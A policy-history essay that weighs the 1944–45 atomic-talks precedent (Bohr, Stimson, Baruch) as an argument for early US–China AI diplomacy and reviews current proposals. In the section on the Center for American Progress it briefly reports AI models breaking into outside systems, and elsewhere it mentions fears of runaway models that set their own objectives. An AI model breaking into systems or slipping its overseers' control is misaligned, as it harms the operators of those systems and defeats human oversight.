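# Talking to a rival before a decisive technology matures: the 1944–45 atomic precedent in arguments for US–China AI talks

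## What was proposed in 1944 and 1945, and what argument is drawn from it?

During the Second World War the United States, with British help, built the first atomic bombs in a secret programme called the Manhattan Project. The two countries told the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany, nothing about the work. A few people inside the programme thought this was a mistake. Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist, wanted Washington and London to raise the subject with Moscow before the bomb was ready. Five weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Henry Stimson, the US Secretary of War, proposed making a direct offer to the Soviet government. Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill turned Bohr down, and Harry Truman never made the offer Stimson proposed. The US atomic monopoly lasted from July 1945 until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

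Some writers on AI governance treat this history as a precedent for the United States and China. Their early-engagement argument is that a country leading in a dangerous technology should open talks with its main rival before the technology is decisive, because agreement gets harder afterwards. The men involved in 1944 and 1945 wanted different things, though brief accounts can make their proposals seem like a single idea that statesmen ignored. The United States would have given up little by telling Moscow that the project existed, more by exchanging scientific information, and a military advantage by agreeing to limits on bombs. Evidence that one of these steps might have worked therefore doesn't show that the others might have.

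### Bohr's proposal and its refusal

Bohr escaped from occupied Denmark in the autumn of 1943 and learned in England how far the project had got. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the Los Alamos laboratory that designed the bomb, later explained Bohr's thinking in lectures that The New York Review of Books published in shortened form. Bohr did not expect the wartime alliance to survive the peace as things stood, and he foresaw an arms race. He also thought that what took an immense effort in 1943 would be much easier by 1953 or 1963, so a lead built on secrecy would not last. In his view, effective control would need an "open world", in which no country could hide anything that threatened the others. Bohr knew that this ran against the habits of the Soviet government, which was why he wanted to approach it early. He thought it might behave differently if its allies offered scientific and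 industrial cooperation before the alliance ended.

He put the case to Roosevelt in a memorandum of 3 July 1944, parts of which Bohr (1950) published in an open letter, *Bohr Letter to UN*. He wrote that without timely agreement on control, any temporary advantage might be "outweighed by a perpetual menace to human security". In another passage, which Oppenheimer quoted, Bohr argued that governments could judge one another's sincerity only when they discussed what concessions each would make. On this reasoning, the talks would show whether the Soviet Union would cooperate, and nobody had to assume the answer beforehand. Bohr nevertheless expected Moscow to welcome the approach and to cooperate loyally in enforcing controls.

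In his second memorandum, of March 1945, Bohr suggested that governments begin by asking only what attitude each would take if the known possibilities of atomic physics came true, which required no technical disclosure. A long extract appears in the 1964 Los Alamos lecture that Meade (2023) edited under the title *J. Robert Oppenheimer*. Bohr ultimately wanted universal access to scientific information and international control over every major technical enterprise, including military ones, but he left out most of the steps in between. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), whose *International Control of Powerful Technology* searches the period for lessons about AI, note that he gave no specifics on stages, verification, raw materials or the disposal of existing plants and weapons.

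Bohr needed the support of both Roosevelt and Churchill. The Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control* explains that the Quebec Agreement of August 1943 barred each government from passing information about the bomb to anyone else without the other's consent. Roosevelt seemed approachable. Felix Frankfurter, a Supreme Court justice and friend of the president, described Bohr's ideas to him early in 1944 and received some encouragement, which Bohr relayed to London in April. There Bohr received a letter, sent through the Soviet Embassy, in which the physicist Pyotr Kapitza invited him to work in the Soviet Union. Bohr sent a friendly but noncommittal reply and concluded that the Russians were interested in practical nuclear problems.

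Bohr's meeting with Churchill in May went badly. By Oppenheimer's account, Churchill and his scientific adviser, Lord Cherwell, bickered and Bohr could hardly speak. Afterwards Bohr (1944) tried to repair the damage in the *Bohr Letter to Churchill* of 22 May. Most of it praises the American plants and the harmony between British and American scientists. Bohr touches on "an eventual competition" over the weapon and on the problem of control, but he never mentions the Soviet Union. Oppenheimer knew of no reply. Roosevelt saw Bohr in late August, and Bohr left greatly encouraged.

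Within a month, Roosevelt and Churchill had decided against Bohr. They met at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park, New York, on 18 September 1944 (the 19th, according to a British official's marginal note on one copy) and initialled a short note. The *Hyde Park Aide-Mémoire* (Roosevelt and Churchill, 1944) rejected the suggestion "that the world should be informed" about the bomb with a view to an international agreement. It left open the use of the bomb against Japan, promised full collaboration between the two countries after the war, and called for enquiries into Bohr to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Roosevelt showed the note to none of his advisers, and Stimson had to ask the British for a copy before the Potsdam conference of July 1945. The official American edition prints the note with Churchill's covering note, *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of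 War (Stimson)*, but replaces the clause about Bohr with an ellipsis.

Bohr had suggested that someone with Roosevelt's authority speak privately to Stalin, or to someone with Stalin's authority, and that any public announcement wait until they had reached an understanding. The two leaders were not the only ones who misunderstood him. Vannevar Bush, who ran the US government's wartime research, attended a White House conversation on 22 September at which Cherwell and Roosevelt discussed Bohr. *Bush's Memo of Conference* (Bush, 1944) records that he understood the proposal to involve immediate disclosure, a threat against Germany, and a peace maintained by the Americans and the British. The last item is nearly the opposite of what Bohr wanted.

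A clearer speaker probably would not have succeeded either. Three days later, in a *Memorandum to Dr. Conant*, Bush (1944) reported telling Stimson that Roosevelt evidently thought he and Churchill could hold the bomb closely after the war and use it "to control the peace of the world". Churchill had wanted an Anglo-American monopoly since at least 1943. Leaders with that plan had reason to refuse Bohr's proposal however clearly he explained it.

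### Exchange of science, and a remark at Potsdam

Bush thought the plan dangerous. He expected it to drive the Soviet Union into extraordinary secret efforts and to end in a clash, "say 20 years from now". With Stimson's encouragement, he and James Conant, the chemist who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, wrote an alternative at the end of September 1944. They estimated that the Soviets could have a bomb in three or four years. They proposed free exchange of all scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors would have access to laboratories, factories and military sites everywhere. Manufacturing and military details would stay secret. Neither Bush nor Stimson forwarded the paper to Roosevelt.

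The proposal assumed that openness among scientists would itself expose a secret programme. In October 1944 Bush applied the same idea to biological weapons, suggesting to Conant that regular contact between the world's biologists would give a fair chance of detecting preparations for biological war. In *Biological Warfare*, the historian Alex Wellerstein (2012) objects that "an invitation to a conference is not a verification mechanism," since a state can run a shadow programme and some scientists will happily deceive their colleagues. This criticism applies directly to the biological scheme but less to the atomic memorandum, because there Bush and Conant had also asked for inspectors.

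Roosevelt died in April 1945. Truman, his successor, had only just learned of the project and knew nothing of the Hyde Park note. In May Stimson set up an Interim Committee to advise on the bomb. In its discussions, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, thought the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, favored the main alternative to early talks, which was to press ahead alone and use the monopoly to make Moscow more manageable. Even so, on 21 June the committee followed Oppenheimer and other scientists in recommending that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb and the plan to use it on Japan. The committee added that he might also propose later discussions on making the bomb "an aid to peace".

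Stimson's own advice was more guarded. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945), he told British and Canadian colleagues on 4 July that he had advised Truman to watch the atmosphere at Potsdam. If the three allies were being frank with one another on other questions, Truman could tell Stalin that work on atomic fission for war was going well and that an attempt to use a weapon would follow shortly. If the weapon worked, the allies would need to discuss how to handle it in the interests of peace. If Stalin pressed for details, Truman could decline to say more for the time being.

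Stimson then saw Soviet rule in Germany at first hand and lost his confidence. On 21 July he gave Truman a paper, *Reflections on the Basic Problems Which Confront Us*, in which he argued that no world organisation could control atomic energy effectively if one of its leading members was a state run by secret police. He wrote that the United States should go slowly in any disclosure and look for ways to bring about freedom inside Russia, using America's head start and Russia's wish to take part. He told Truman that these were not his matured opinions. Truman handed the paper back the next day and said he agreed with it.

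On 24 July, Truman told Stalin much less than the Interim Committee had advised. No official record of the exchange has been found, and the State Department's *Editor's Note* on it relies on four memoirs. Truman recalled that he "casually mentioned" a new weapon of unusual destructive force and that Stalin showed no special interest. Byrnes remembered Truman reporting a more definite statement, that the United States had a bomb far more destructive than any other and would use it very soon unless Japan surrendered. Truman does not call the weapon atomic or propose talks about it in any of the four accounts. Stalin already knew of the project from his spies, so he learned little about the bomb, though the exchange gave him some indication of how much his ally was prepared to tell him.

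### Stimson's offer and the Cabinet

By September Stimson had changed his mind again. In a covering letter to his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman*, Stimson (1945) recalled his July doubts about sharing the bomb with a police state and explained why he had abandoned the conclusion he had drawn from them. He still wanted Russia to become freer, but he no longer believed the United States could use the bomb to press for this, because the Soviets would resent any demand for internal change and become less likely to agree to anything. He thought liberalisation would be slow and the approach to the Soviets could not wait for it.

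In his memorandum of 11 September 1945, Stimson argued that many people already saw the bomb as a counterweight to Soviet influence in Europe, and that Soviet leaders were bound to notice. If the Americans and British kept it to themselves, the Soviets would start a secret arms race "of a rather desperate character", and there were signs that they had already begun. Stimson cared far less about whether they got the bomb in four years or twenty than about whether they would be "willing and cooperative partners" when they did. He thought the worst approach was to go on negotiating about other things with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip", since this would feed Soviet suspicion and speed up Soviet work on the bomb.

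Stimson admitted that this was a gamble on Soviet good faith and might help the Soviet Union build its first bomb a little sooner, but he thought that not taking the gamble was riskier.

Stimson asked for much more than Bohr's opening conversation. The United States would offer to stop making and improving atomic bombs if Britain and the Soviet Union did the same. It would impound the bombs it had, provided that none of the three governments would use one in war unless all agreed. It might also share future benefits of atomic energy for commercial and humanitarian purposes. Stimson wanted Washington to make the offer directly to Moscow after discussing it with the British, and he ranked this point above every other. He thought the Soviets would not take a conference of many small nations seriously, and that France, China and the United Nations could come in later. His memorandum has no provision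 for inspection. In June he had briefed Truman on a scheme with a control committee that had complete power to inspect, and had insisted on disclosing no secrets until such control was in place. By September he was relying on trust, which is the weakest part of the plan if trust was what was lacking in 1945.

Truman put the subject to his Cabinet on 21 September. According to the Truman Library's *Cabinet Meeting, Friday, September 21, 1945* (1945), Stimson argued that "the secret will give itself away". Six of those present agreed with him, among them Dean Acheson of the State Department and Robert Patterson, Stimson's deputy. Three more leaned towards his view but wanted six months' delay or further study. Fred Vinson, the Treasury Secretary, opposed him, with support from the Attorney General and the Secretary of Agriculture. Vinson asked why the United States should give everything and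 receive nothing, and recalled how the country had scrapped much of its navy and then slept until Japan attacked.

Vinson was answering a proposal that Stimson had not made. Truman, too, told the meeting that they were "only thinking of an interchange of scientific knowledge", not industrial knowledge. The official notes don't record anyone discussing the halt in production or the impounding of bombs, which were the substance of the memorandum. The N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Bomb Secret* carried an even less accurate account from the New York Times, which said the Cabinet had considered a plan by Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, to reveal the secret of the bomb to Russia. This was the second time in a year that people had taken a proposal for talks to be a proposal for disclosure.

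Truman asked for views in writing. *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman* backed Stimson in full and corrected the misreading that his recommendations included revealing how to produce atomic weapons. Citing the people who had built the bomb, Patterson argued that the Soviet Union could produce one unaided in four to twenty years, and that a war with the bombs an arms race would yield might end civilisation. James Forrestal, the Navy Secretary, disagreed. According to a catalogue entry, *Pages 67-68 from Truman. Papers of Harry S Truman. President's Secretary's Files* (2023), he urged Truman to bide his time and, failing that, to take the question to the UN Security Council, the sort of forum Stimson wanted to avoid. In State Department minutes from October, Byrnes says he had "begged" Stimson not to recommend any discussion of international consultation,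 because too little was known about atomic energy or the future state of the world.

### The Baruch Plan

The United States eventually offered international control, the 1940s term for placing atomic weapons and the technology behind them under agreed international rules or an international body. In December 1945 the Soviets agreed to a United Nations commission on atomic energy. A panel led by Acheson and David Lilienthal, with Oppenheimer as its leading scientist, then designed an international authority that would own the world's uranium and run every dangerous activity. Bernard Baruch, the financier whom Truman sent to present the plan in June 1946, toughened it by adding swift punishment for violators, with no Security Council veto to protect them. His plan would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and the United States would give up its bombs only at a late stage. Andrei Gromyko,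 replying for the Soviet Union, reversed the order. He proposed first banning atomic weapons and destroying all stocks within three months, with the veto intact. In the vote that December, ten members backed Baruch, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a refusal.

Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. According to Summerscales (2026) in *The Race to Nonproliferation*, Oppenheimer blamed Soviet non-cooperation but also the American choice of UN forums over direct talks at the highest level. The episode is therefore ambiguous evidence about early engagement. Supporters of early talks can argue that the offer came too late, in public and with a threat attached, while sceptics can argue that a government that refused to admit inspectors in 1946 would also have refused in 1944.

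| Proposal | What Moscow would have received | What the United States would have given up |
|---|---|---|
| Bohr, 1944 | Word of the project and an invitation to discuss control | At first, only the secrecy of the project's existence |
| Bush and Conant, September 1944 | Scientific findings, but no manufacturing details | Scientific secrecy, and plants closed to inspectors |
| Interim Committee, June 1945 | Notice of the bomb and its coming use, perhaps talks later | Surprise |
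| Stimson, September 1945 | A mutual halt, impounded bombs, shared civilian benefits | New bombs, and the freedom to use existing ones alone |
| Baruch, June 1946 | A place in an international system without a veto | Its bombs, at a late stage |

### The argument in five premises

People who appeal to this history rarely set out every step. The early-engagement argument needs five.

1. An opening existed. There was a time when American leaders could have made a serious approach to Moscow. The Cabinet notes support this for September 1945, when half a dozen senior officials backed Stimson outright and Truman had not ruled him out. The case for 1944 is thinner, because the two men who had to consent wanted something else. An opening is also less than a missed opportunity, which is a past moment at which a different choice, open to the leaders of the time, would probably have produced a better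 outcome. What it takes to show that is a question about evidence, and it comes before any verdict on Bohr or Stimson.

2. The rival might have responded. This turns on whether Stalin would have accepted limits if Washington had gone to him earlier. Oppenheimer, who admired Bohr, said in the lecture that Meade edited that nothing he knew of Stalin's behaviour gave "any shred of hope on that score". He added that Bohr had meant the approach itself to change the situation. That is a fair reply, but a costly one, since Stalin's conduct without the approach then cannot refute Bohr's idea and cannot support it either.

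3. The leader held something worth offering. A leader's offer is a proposal by the side that is ahead to share information, accept limits or give up an advantage in return for restraint by the rival. Its value depends on how long the lead will last. Groves's twenty years made the monopoly look like an asset to keep, while Bush and Conant's three or four made it look like one to trade before it expired. At an October 1945 meeting, State Department minutes have a supporter of Stimson's approach putting the life of the secret at five to fifteen years. The Soviet test came after four. Two questions bear on this premise: whether spying had already given the secret away, and whether the United States today has a lead in AI large enough to bargain with.

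4. Waiting made agreement harder. Bohr warned in March 1945 that if preparations for competition were already far advanced, a late approach would look like "an attempt at coercion in which no great nation can be expected to acquiesce". Stimson made the same point with his weapon on the hip. They set different deadlines, however. Bohr wanted to go before the bomb existed, and Stimson thought that a month after its use was still in time, so an advocate who cites both has not yet said when it becomes too late. Byrnes held the rival view, that strength first would bring better terms later. He gave it up within months: Zaidi and Dafoe report that he accepted a cooperative plan in December 1945 after finding that the bomb did not help him in negotiations with the Soviets. Whether a leader should secure its advantage first or talk now is the same dispute in its present form.

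5. AI today is alike in these respects. Even a complete case about 1945 gives no guidance on AI unless the resemblance holds where it matters. Several questions test it: whether China is as committed to its own AI as Stalin was to his bomb, whether early talks should exchange science or discuss risks, and what the talks held so far have achieved.

### The AI side of the comparison

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called model weights, that the developer sets by training the model on data. Anyone with the weights and enough computers can run the model, so a spy who copies the weights has taken the finished product. In 1945, a government whose spy had copied a bomb design still had to build factories to make the bomb.

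Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and they cannot recall the copies afterwards. A government that offered a rival access to one of these open-weight models would be offering something the rival already had.

Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI models, and it comes mainly from advanced chips. Arguments about control often compare it to uranium in the Acheson–Lilienthal plan, as the physical ingredient without which knowledge is not enough. Export controls are government limits on selling chips, chipmaking tools or related services to another country. Washington first imposed broad controls on advanced AI chips bound for China in October 2022. Such controls are a way to protect a lead, and the leading country could offer to ease them.

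Zaidi and Dafoe think the atomic case is worth studying, but they list many ways in which it differs from AI. Private companies develop most AI, while governments controlled and paid for early atomic work. AI is already in use across the economy, and more people know how to build it. Its accident risks are harder to picture than a ruined city. Outsiders can detect a nuclear test, and governments could restrict uranium without disturbing much industry; neither has an easy equivalent in AI. There is also no obvious point at which more AI stops being useful to a state, whereas further warheads add little once a country can be sure of striking back after an attack.

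These differences mostly make an agreement harder to design and check, which counts against a Stimson-style bargain more than against a Bohr-style first conversation. Other differences favour talking. Zaidi and Dafoe judged in 2021 that present-day great powers knew more about each other than Washington and Moscow did in 1945, and were in less of a zero-sum contest, where one side's gain is the other's loss. Nic Lewis, a historian at Los Alamos whom Summerscales interviewed, asked, "Are we in September 1945, for AI?" By then the bomb had destroyed two cities and the leader's advantage was plain to everyone, so Bohr would have considered it late for a first conversation.

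## Who uses this history to call for US–China AI talks, and what do they ask for?

Few people who call for US–China AI talks mention Bohr or Stimson. Some cite the Baruch Plan of 1946, and more cite Cold War agreements from the 1960s onward, such as the test bans and the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile launchers. Bohr and Stimson gave reasons to talk before the rival has the technology. Under the Baruch Plan, the country with the lead offered international control, and its rival rejected the terms. The arms control agreements came after the Soviet Union had built the bomb, which suggests that serious bargaining can, or perhaps must, wait until both sides have the technology.

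### Stimson and Bohr as precedents

Henry Kissinger, the former US Secretary of State, and Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, cited Stimson's example in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (Foreign Affairs, October 2023). They write that Stimson proposed sharing the American monopoly on the bomb with Stalin and Churchill so that the great powers could together stop it from spreading. By their account, Truman had Dean Acheson work out a way to do this, Acheson settled on an international authority, and Baruch took the plan to the United Nations, where Gromyko rejected it.

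This account confuses Stimson's proposal with Acheson's. Stimson proposed a direct bargain with Moscow, and Patterson described its aim to Truman as an agreement to limit the use of the bomb in war and encourage peaceful uses of atomic energy. The confusion is understandable, since Stimson himself wrote of "sharing the atomic bomb with Russia" in his covering letter. But the difference matters, because the Soviet refusal in 1946 counts as a failure of Stimson's idea only if Acheson's plan was the same as his. Otherwise, nobody ever tested Stimson's idea.

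Kissinger and Allison count the early schemes for control among the failures, and they don't argue that Truman should have taken Stimson's advice. They blame sovereignty, writing that no great power has ever given up a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. For the same reason, they reject three proposals from 2023: Elon Musk's six-month pause in AI development, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the psychologist Gary Marcus's call for a global governing body. This objection doesn't fit the pause well, because companies can stop for six months without their governments handing authority to anyone.

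In 2023, Kissinger and Allison argued that only the United States and China had the talent, institutions and computing capacity to train the most advanced models, so the two countries had a "narrow window of opportunity" to agree on guidelines. Arms control had taken decades, and they thought AI was moving too fast to wait that long. They wanted limits in place before each country built AI into its security system and before machines began to set their own objectives, which some experts then expected within five years.

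For Kissinger and Allison, the window for talks closes when other countries catch up with the two leaders, whereas Stimson worried about the Soviet Union catching up with the United States. Kissinger and Allison's case for urgency therefore doesn't depend on the United States being ahead of China or having anything to offer.

Kissinger and Allison first proposed that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping meet privately, perhaps after the Asia-Pacific summit in San Francisco that November. Each would explain how he judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it was keeping its companies from exporting dangers. A group of American and Chinese scientists would then prepare the next round, as in Track 2 talks, which are unofficial talks between experts. Formal negotiations would follow, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes, and would lead towards an agency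 like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear sites. The proposed exchange between the leaders resembles the opening question that Bohr suggested in March 1945, though Kissinger and Allison don't mention him.

In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford, calls Bohr's plan a promising way to avoid a cold war. With hindsight, Ord thinks the United States had little to lose by it, because Soviet spies had already obtained the technology. But he is unsure how much the plan would have helped, or whether it was a good idea given what people knew in 1944. The last doubt matters most for AI, because a government deciding whether to approach a rival today can't be certain what the rival's spies have taken.

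Ord overstates the opportunity in 1944. In his account, Bohr won Roosevelt over with a written document, Roosevelt sent him to London, and Churchill blocked the plan. But Bohr wrote his memorandum for Roosevelt after meeting Churchill, and Roosevelt soon sided with Churchill. Ord also describes the plan as one to share the weapon and make the Soviets full partners, much more than the exploratory conversation Bohr wanted to start with.

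Ord draws two lessons for AI from the Manhattan Project, and neither involves talking to a rival. Important ideas leaked from the project within roughly two months to two years, so Ord argues that developers can't plan to build powerful AI first and then use their lead to make it safe. Ord also thinks it was a mistake to shut the scientists out of policy, because they had thought harder than the politicians about what the bomb would do to the world.

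One can agree with Bohr and still doubt that talks would change much. Secrecy did not prevent an arms race, and Ord notes that the Soviets expanded their programme again immediately after Hiroshima, so Bohr had good reason to worry about both secrecy and how the world would first learn of the bomb. But new technologies usually get cheaper to build over time, so if two governments agree to delay one, several others may develop it at the same time as they do.

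### The Baruch Plan as a model

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, presents the Baruch Plan as a missed opportunity. *Cold War to Code War* (2024) contrasts the plan with later close calls: the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Soviet fear in 1983 that a NATO exercise was cover for an attack, and the Russian alarm over a Norwegian research rocket in 1995. This comparison assumes that the plan would have worked if the Soviet Union had accepted it. Both governments would have had to keep admitting inspectors through decades of hostility, and ControlAI gives no evidence that they would have.

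Like Kissinger and Allison, ControlAI attributes the failure to countries' unwillingness to give up sovereignty. Kissinger and Allison conclude that such schemes fail, while ControlAI argues that designers should make the concession less painful. It suggests shared technical standards and code repositories, and outside audits of AI systems. An international body would also fund beneficial uses of AI, to give every member a stake. ControlAI doesn't address these proposals to China specifically.

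The audits draw on SALT, whose parties checked on each other largely from a distance, with less need for inspectors on the ground. Satellites could count missile silos, but AI is harder to monitor this way. Kissinger and Allison point out that it is digital and that outsiders have trouble observing how a country deploys it. AI audits would require much more cooperation from the country being audited than satellite monitoring did.

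The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI, which the Italian activist Rufo Guerreschi convened in July 2024, takes the precedent more literally. In a funding appeal from early 2026, Guerreschi calls for Donald Trump and Xi to lead a global treaty that would reliably prevent superintelligence and grave misuse of AI and reduce the concentration of power and wealth. He also cites the fact that Baruch presented his plan on the day Trump was born. The coalition consists of ten non-governmental organisations and more than forty advisers, and it was spending about $7,500 a month. It lobbies about a dozen people who might sway Trump, including Vice President JD Vance, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon.

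Guerreschi also names five prominent people as having called for the Baruch model or endorsed it, but the coalition's own descriptions of what they said vary in strength. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio called it "an important avenue to explore". The coalition credits Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, with suggesting it. Guerreschi says only that Ian Hogarth, of the UK's AI Safety Institute, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom referred to it. This is evidence that the idea interests leading people in the field, but it falls well short of the "consensus" Guerreschi sees.

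Guerreschi argues that because Xi has repeatedly called for global governance of AI, everything depends on persuading Trump. The events of 1946 give reason to doubt this inference, because the Soviet government also agreed to a UN commission and then objected to nearly every term that mattered.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, surveys scholarship that draws on nuclear history for lessons about AI. Hatz reports the view of Boudreaux and colleagues that Moscow rejected the Baruch Plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. They expect a rival to object in the same way to any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead. Advocates of a Baruch Plan for AI could try to address this objection, but that may not be enough, since Zaidi and Dafoe found several causes, any of which might have defeated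 the original plan on its own.

The Baruch Plan's failure supports early engagement only if timing helped cause it. Advocates who treat the plan as a model for today usually want to change its terms or its sponsors. People who think Bohr was right to urge early talks would say that by June 1946 better terms could no longer have saved it.

### Arms control between armed rivals

Kissinger and Allison draw most of their history, and most of their optimism, from the period after 1949. They describe how the United States and the Soviet Union informally agreed not to interfere with each other's surveillance, banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, and limited missile defences in 1972. Each government also told the other how it kept its weapons away from rogue actors, since a bomb stolen from either could threaten the other. In 1968 the two governments brought about the Nuclear Nonproliferation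 Treaty, under which most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons.

This record shows that bitter enemies can find common interests, which is reason enough to talk, but it gives less support to the argument for talking early. *Cold War Lessons for AI Dialogue*, a ChinaTalk newsletter essay written a week after American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, dates real negotiation over nuclear forces to when the Soviet Union had nearly reached parity. Even the idea that both sides might be safer if neither could defend itself took time to spread. In 1967 the American Defense Secretary, Robert McNamara, urged the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, to forgo a race in missile defences, and Kosygin replied angrily that defence was moral.

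ChinaTalk therefore calls it absurd to expect either country to restrain its AI development voluntarily before progress reaches an obvious plateau. It finds talks about making each side's work more transparent to the other "at least not unhelpful". It also warns against assuming that any balance will last, because new AI capabilities were arriving every few months, whereas a new weapon in the Cold War generally took about a decade to reach the field.

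One of ChinaTalk's examples does favour Stimson, who had warned Truman that flaunting an American advantage could make the Soviet Union less willing to cooperate. The example is the political scientist Joslyn Barnhart's account of the failed summit of 1960, held after the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane. Barnhart argues that Nikita Khrushchev was close to pursuing détente and would have continued after the incident if Dwight Eisenhower had not flaunted American spying abilities in public. The United States was well ahead in nuclear forces at the time.

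The Cold War record also doesn't fully fit a rule that agreement follows parity. The United States still had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union in 1963, when the two set up a hotline between their capitals and signed the ban on atmospheric tests, but by then each could badly hurt the other. Kissinger and Allison cite an American intelligence estimate from 1962 that Soviet retaliation might kill 62 million Americans even after a successful first strike by Kennedy. Limits on the weapons came later, as the two arsenals became closer in size. If AI follows the same course, measures to reduce accidents and misunderstandings could come well before any cap on what each side builds. That order would suit the kind of conversation Bohr proposed better than Stimson's bargain, which would look premature.

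Niall Ferguson, a historian at Stanford's Hoover Institution, thinks the United States and China should start AI talks without waiting decades. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026) compares the present to the years from August 1945 to August 1949, when only the United States had the atomic bomb, though he admits the analogy is imperfect. In his analogy, the bomb's counterpart is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found serious flaws in widely used software, some of them decades old. In June 2026, Ferguson expected the United States to have this capability, and China to lack it, for at least six months. Anthropic estimated that others would match the model in six to eighteen months.

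Ferguson worries most about what China might do in that interval. Fearing a crippling cyberattack, China might move first against Taiwan, where TSMC makes nearly all of the world's most advanced chips. It might not need to invade. It could claim the right to collect customs duties on Taiwanese imports and leave the United States to decide whether to fight over that claim.

To avoid this, Ferguson wants a rapid détente with an arms control agreement that covers AI. The two countries would use their joint control of advanced AI to stop Mythos-class models from spreading, much as the nonproliferation treaty did for nuclear weapons. Separately, American AI companies would make a binding agreement to stop releasing ever more advanced models to the public.

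Ferguson's paper doesn't mention Bohr, Stimson or Baruch. Ferguson argues that now is the time to talk because, unlike the Soviets, who refused to discuss limits until they had caught up, China should want to discuss them "precisely because it is behind the United States" and exposed to an American attack. But the Soviet Union was also behind and exposed in 1946, and it rejected Baruch's plan. Ferguson answers that the Truman administration showed restraint during its atomic monopoly, and that Beijing has no reason to expect the same from Washington today. Expecting less restraint might lead China to negotiate, but on Ferguson's own account of Taiwan, it might also persuade China to strike.

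The nonproliferation treaty let five countries keep the bombs they had already built. If a similar ban on the spread of Mythos-class models took effect while only American companies had them, China would have to forgo what its rival kept. Boudreaux and colleagues think the same complaint sank the Baruch Plan. If the two countries waited until China had such models, Ferguson's window would have closed. That window is also short, given that the United Nations spent the second half of 1946 on the Baruch Plan alone without reaching agreement.

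Two other proposals from 2026 borrow from nuclear strategy rather than from the first attempts to control nuclear weapons. *AI 2040* (Larsen, Dean, Halstead et al., 2026), a scenario by forecasters including Daniel Kokotajlo, has governments delay superintelligence until 2040 under the threat of "mutually assured compute destruction", a play on the mutual assured destruction that deterred nuclear attack. It would also make all AI research public and let dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, which is closer to Bohr's "open world" than anything Guerreschi or ControlAI asks for.

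The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, wanted Trump to raise military AI with Xi at their May summit in Beijing. Its proposal (CNAS 2026) builds on an agreement Biden and Xi reached in 2024, after a year of diplomacy, that humans, not AI, should always decide whether to use nuclear weapons. CNAS thought Trump could begin by reaffirming that agreement and then go much further.

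### Calls that rest on present interests

A government can have good reasons to talk to a rival that don't depend on the atomic precedent. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank in Washington, published *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) shortly before the official US–China dialogue planned for September 2026. The proposal starts from events of that summer. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems. More than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies then signed an open letter asking the US government to support international efforts to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development.

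The think tank argues that the two governments need only understand how bad losing control of AI would be for them, even if they don't trust each other. In its view, the Chinese Communist Party wants above all to stay in power, and a runaway model that caused chaos across the country could threaten that. The party probably believes it can manage Chinese labs, but it has less reason to be confident in an American company that rushes out a model under pressure from investors. It therefore has a selfish interest in learning what Washington is doing about the risk.

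Five results would have made the September meeting a success in the think tank's eyes:

1. An "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns.
2. An agreed definition of a "genuine security threat" from AI, narrow at first, to separate such threats from ordinary commercial rivalry.
3. A working group on pacing, with a date for its first meeting.
4. A joint declaration that both countries should publish their latest research on aligning and controlling AI.
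5. A joint statement by Trump and Xi.

It also recommended that American officials open with a technical briefing on how an OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and take questions from the Chinese side. It advised against discussing standing American complaints about distillation (training one model on another's outputs to give it some of the other's abilities) or standing Chinese complaints about export controls.

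The fourth item is an offer from the country in the lead, though one that would require it to give up little. The Center for American Progress thinks that publishing some safety research could benefit the United States even if China published nothing in return, because Chinese developers might build it into the open-weight models that people download worldwide. Stimson's offer, by contrast, would have been worthless unless the Soviets signed.

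Self-interest may not be enough for everything on the list. Hatz describes Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that sharing the more complex safety technologies required close technical work and a lot of trust, since each side risked exposing secrets. A hotline would require much less. Joint testing of advanced models, which the think tank wanted the working group to explore, might require more than the two governments can give.

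Others argue from recent diplomacy. Asialink's *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) also starts from the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons and the obstacles to it. Chinese officials tend to distrust American proposals for reducing risk, and Russia had opposed similar wording in multilateral bodies. Even a sentence this bland was hard to agree on, so part of the case for starting talks early is that reaching agreement takes so long.

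Chinese writers also argue for cooperation. Xiao's *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, published by Tsinghua University before Trump's visit to China, argues that safety is one of the few areas where the two countries can still work together, and that they may miss the chance if they discuss AI only as a contest. Xiao bases this argument on the current state of relations. American writers who compare the present to 1945 put China in the position of Stalin's Soviet Union, a comparison unlikely to appeal to a Chinese audience.

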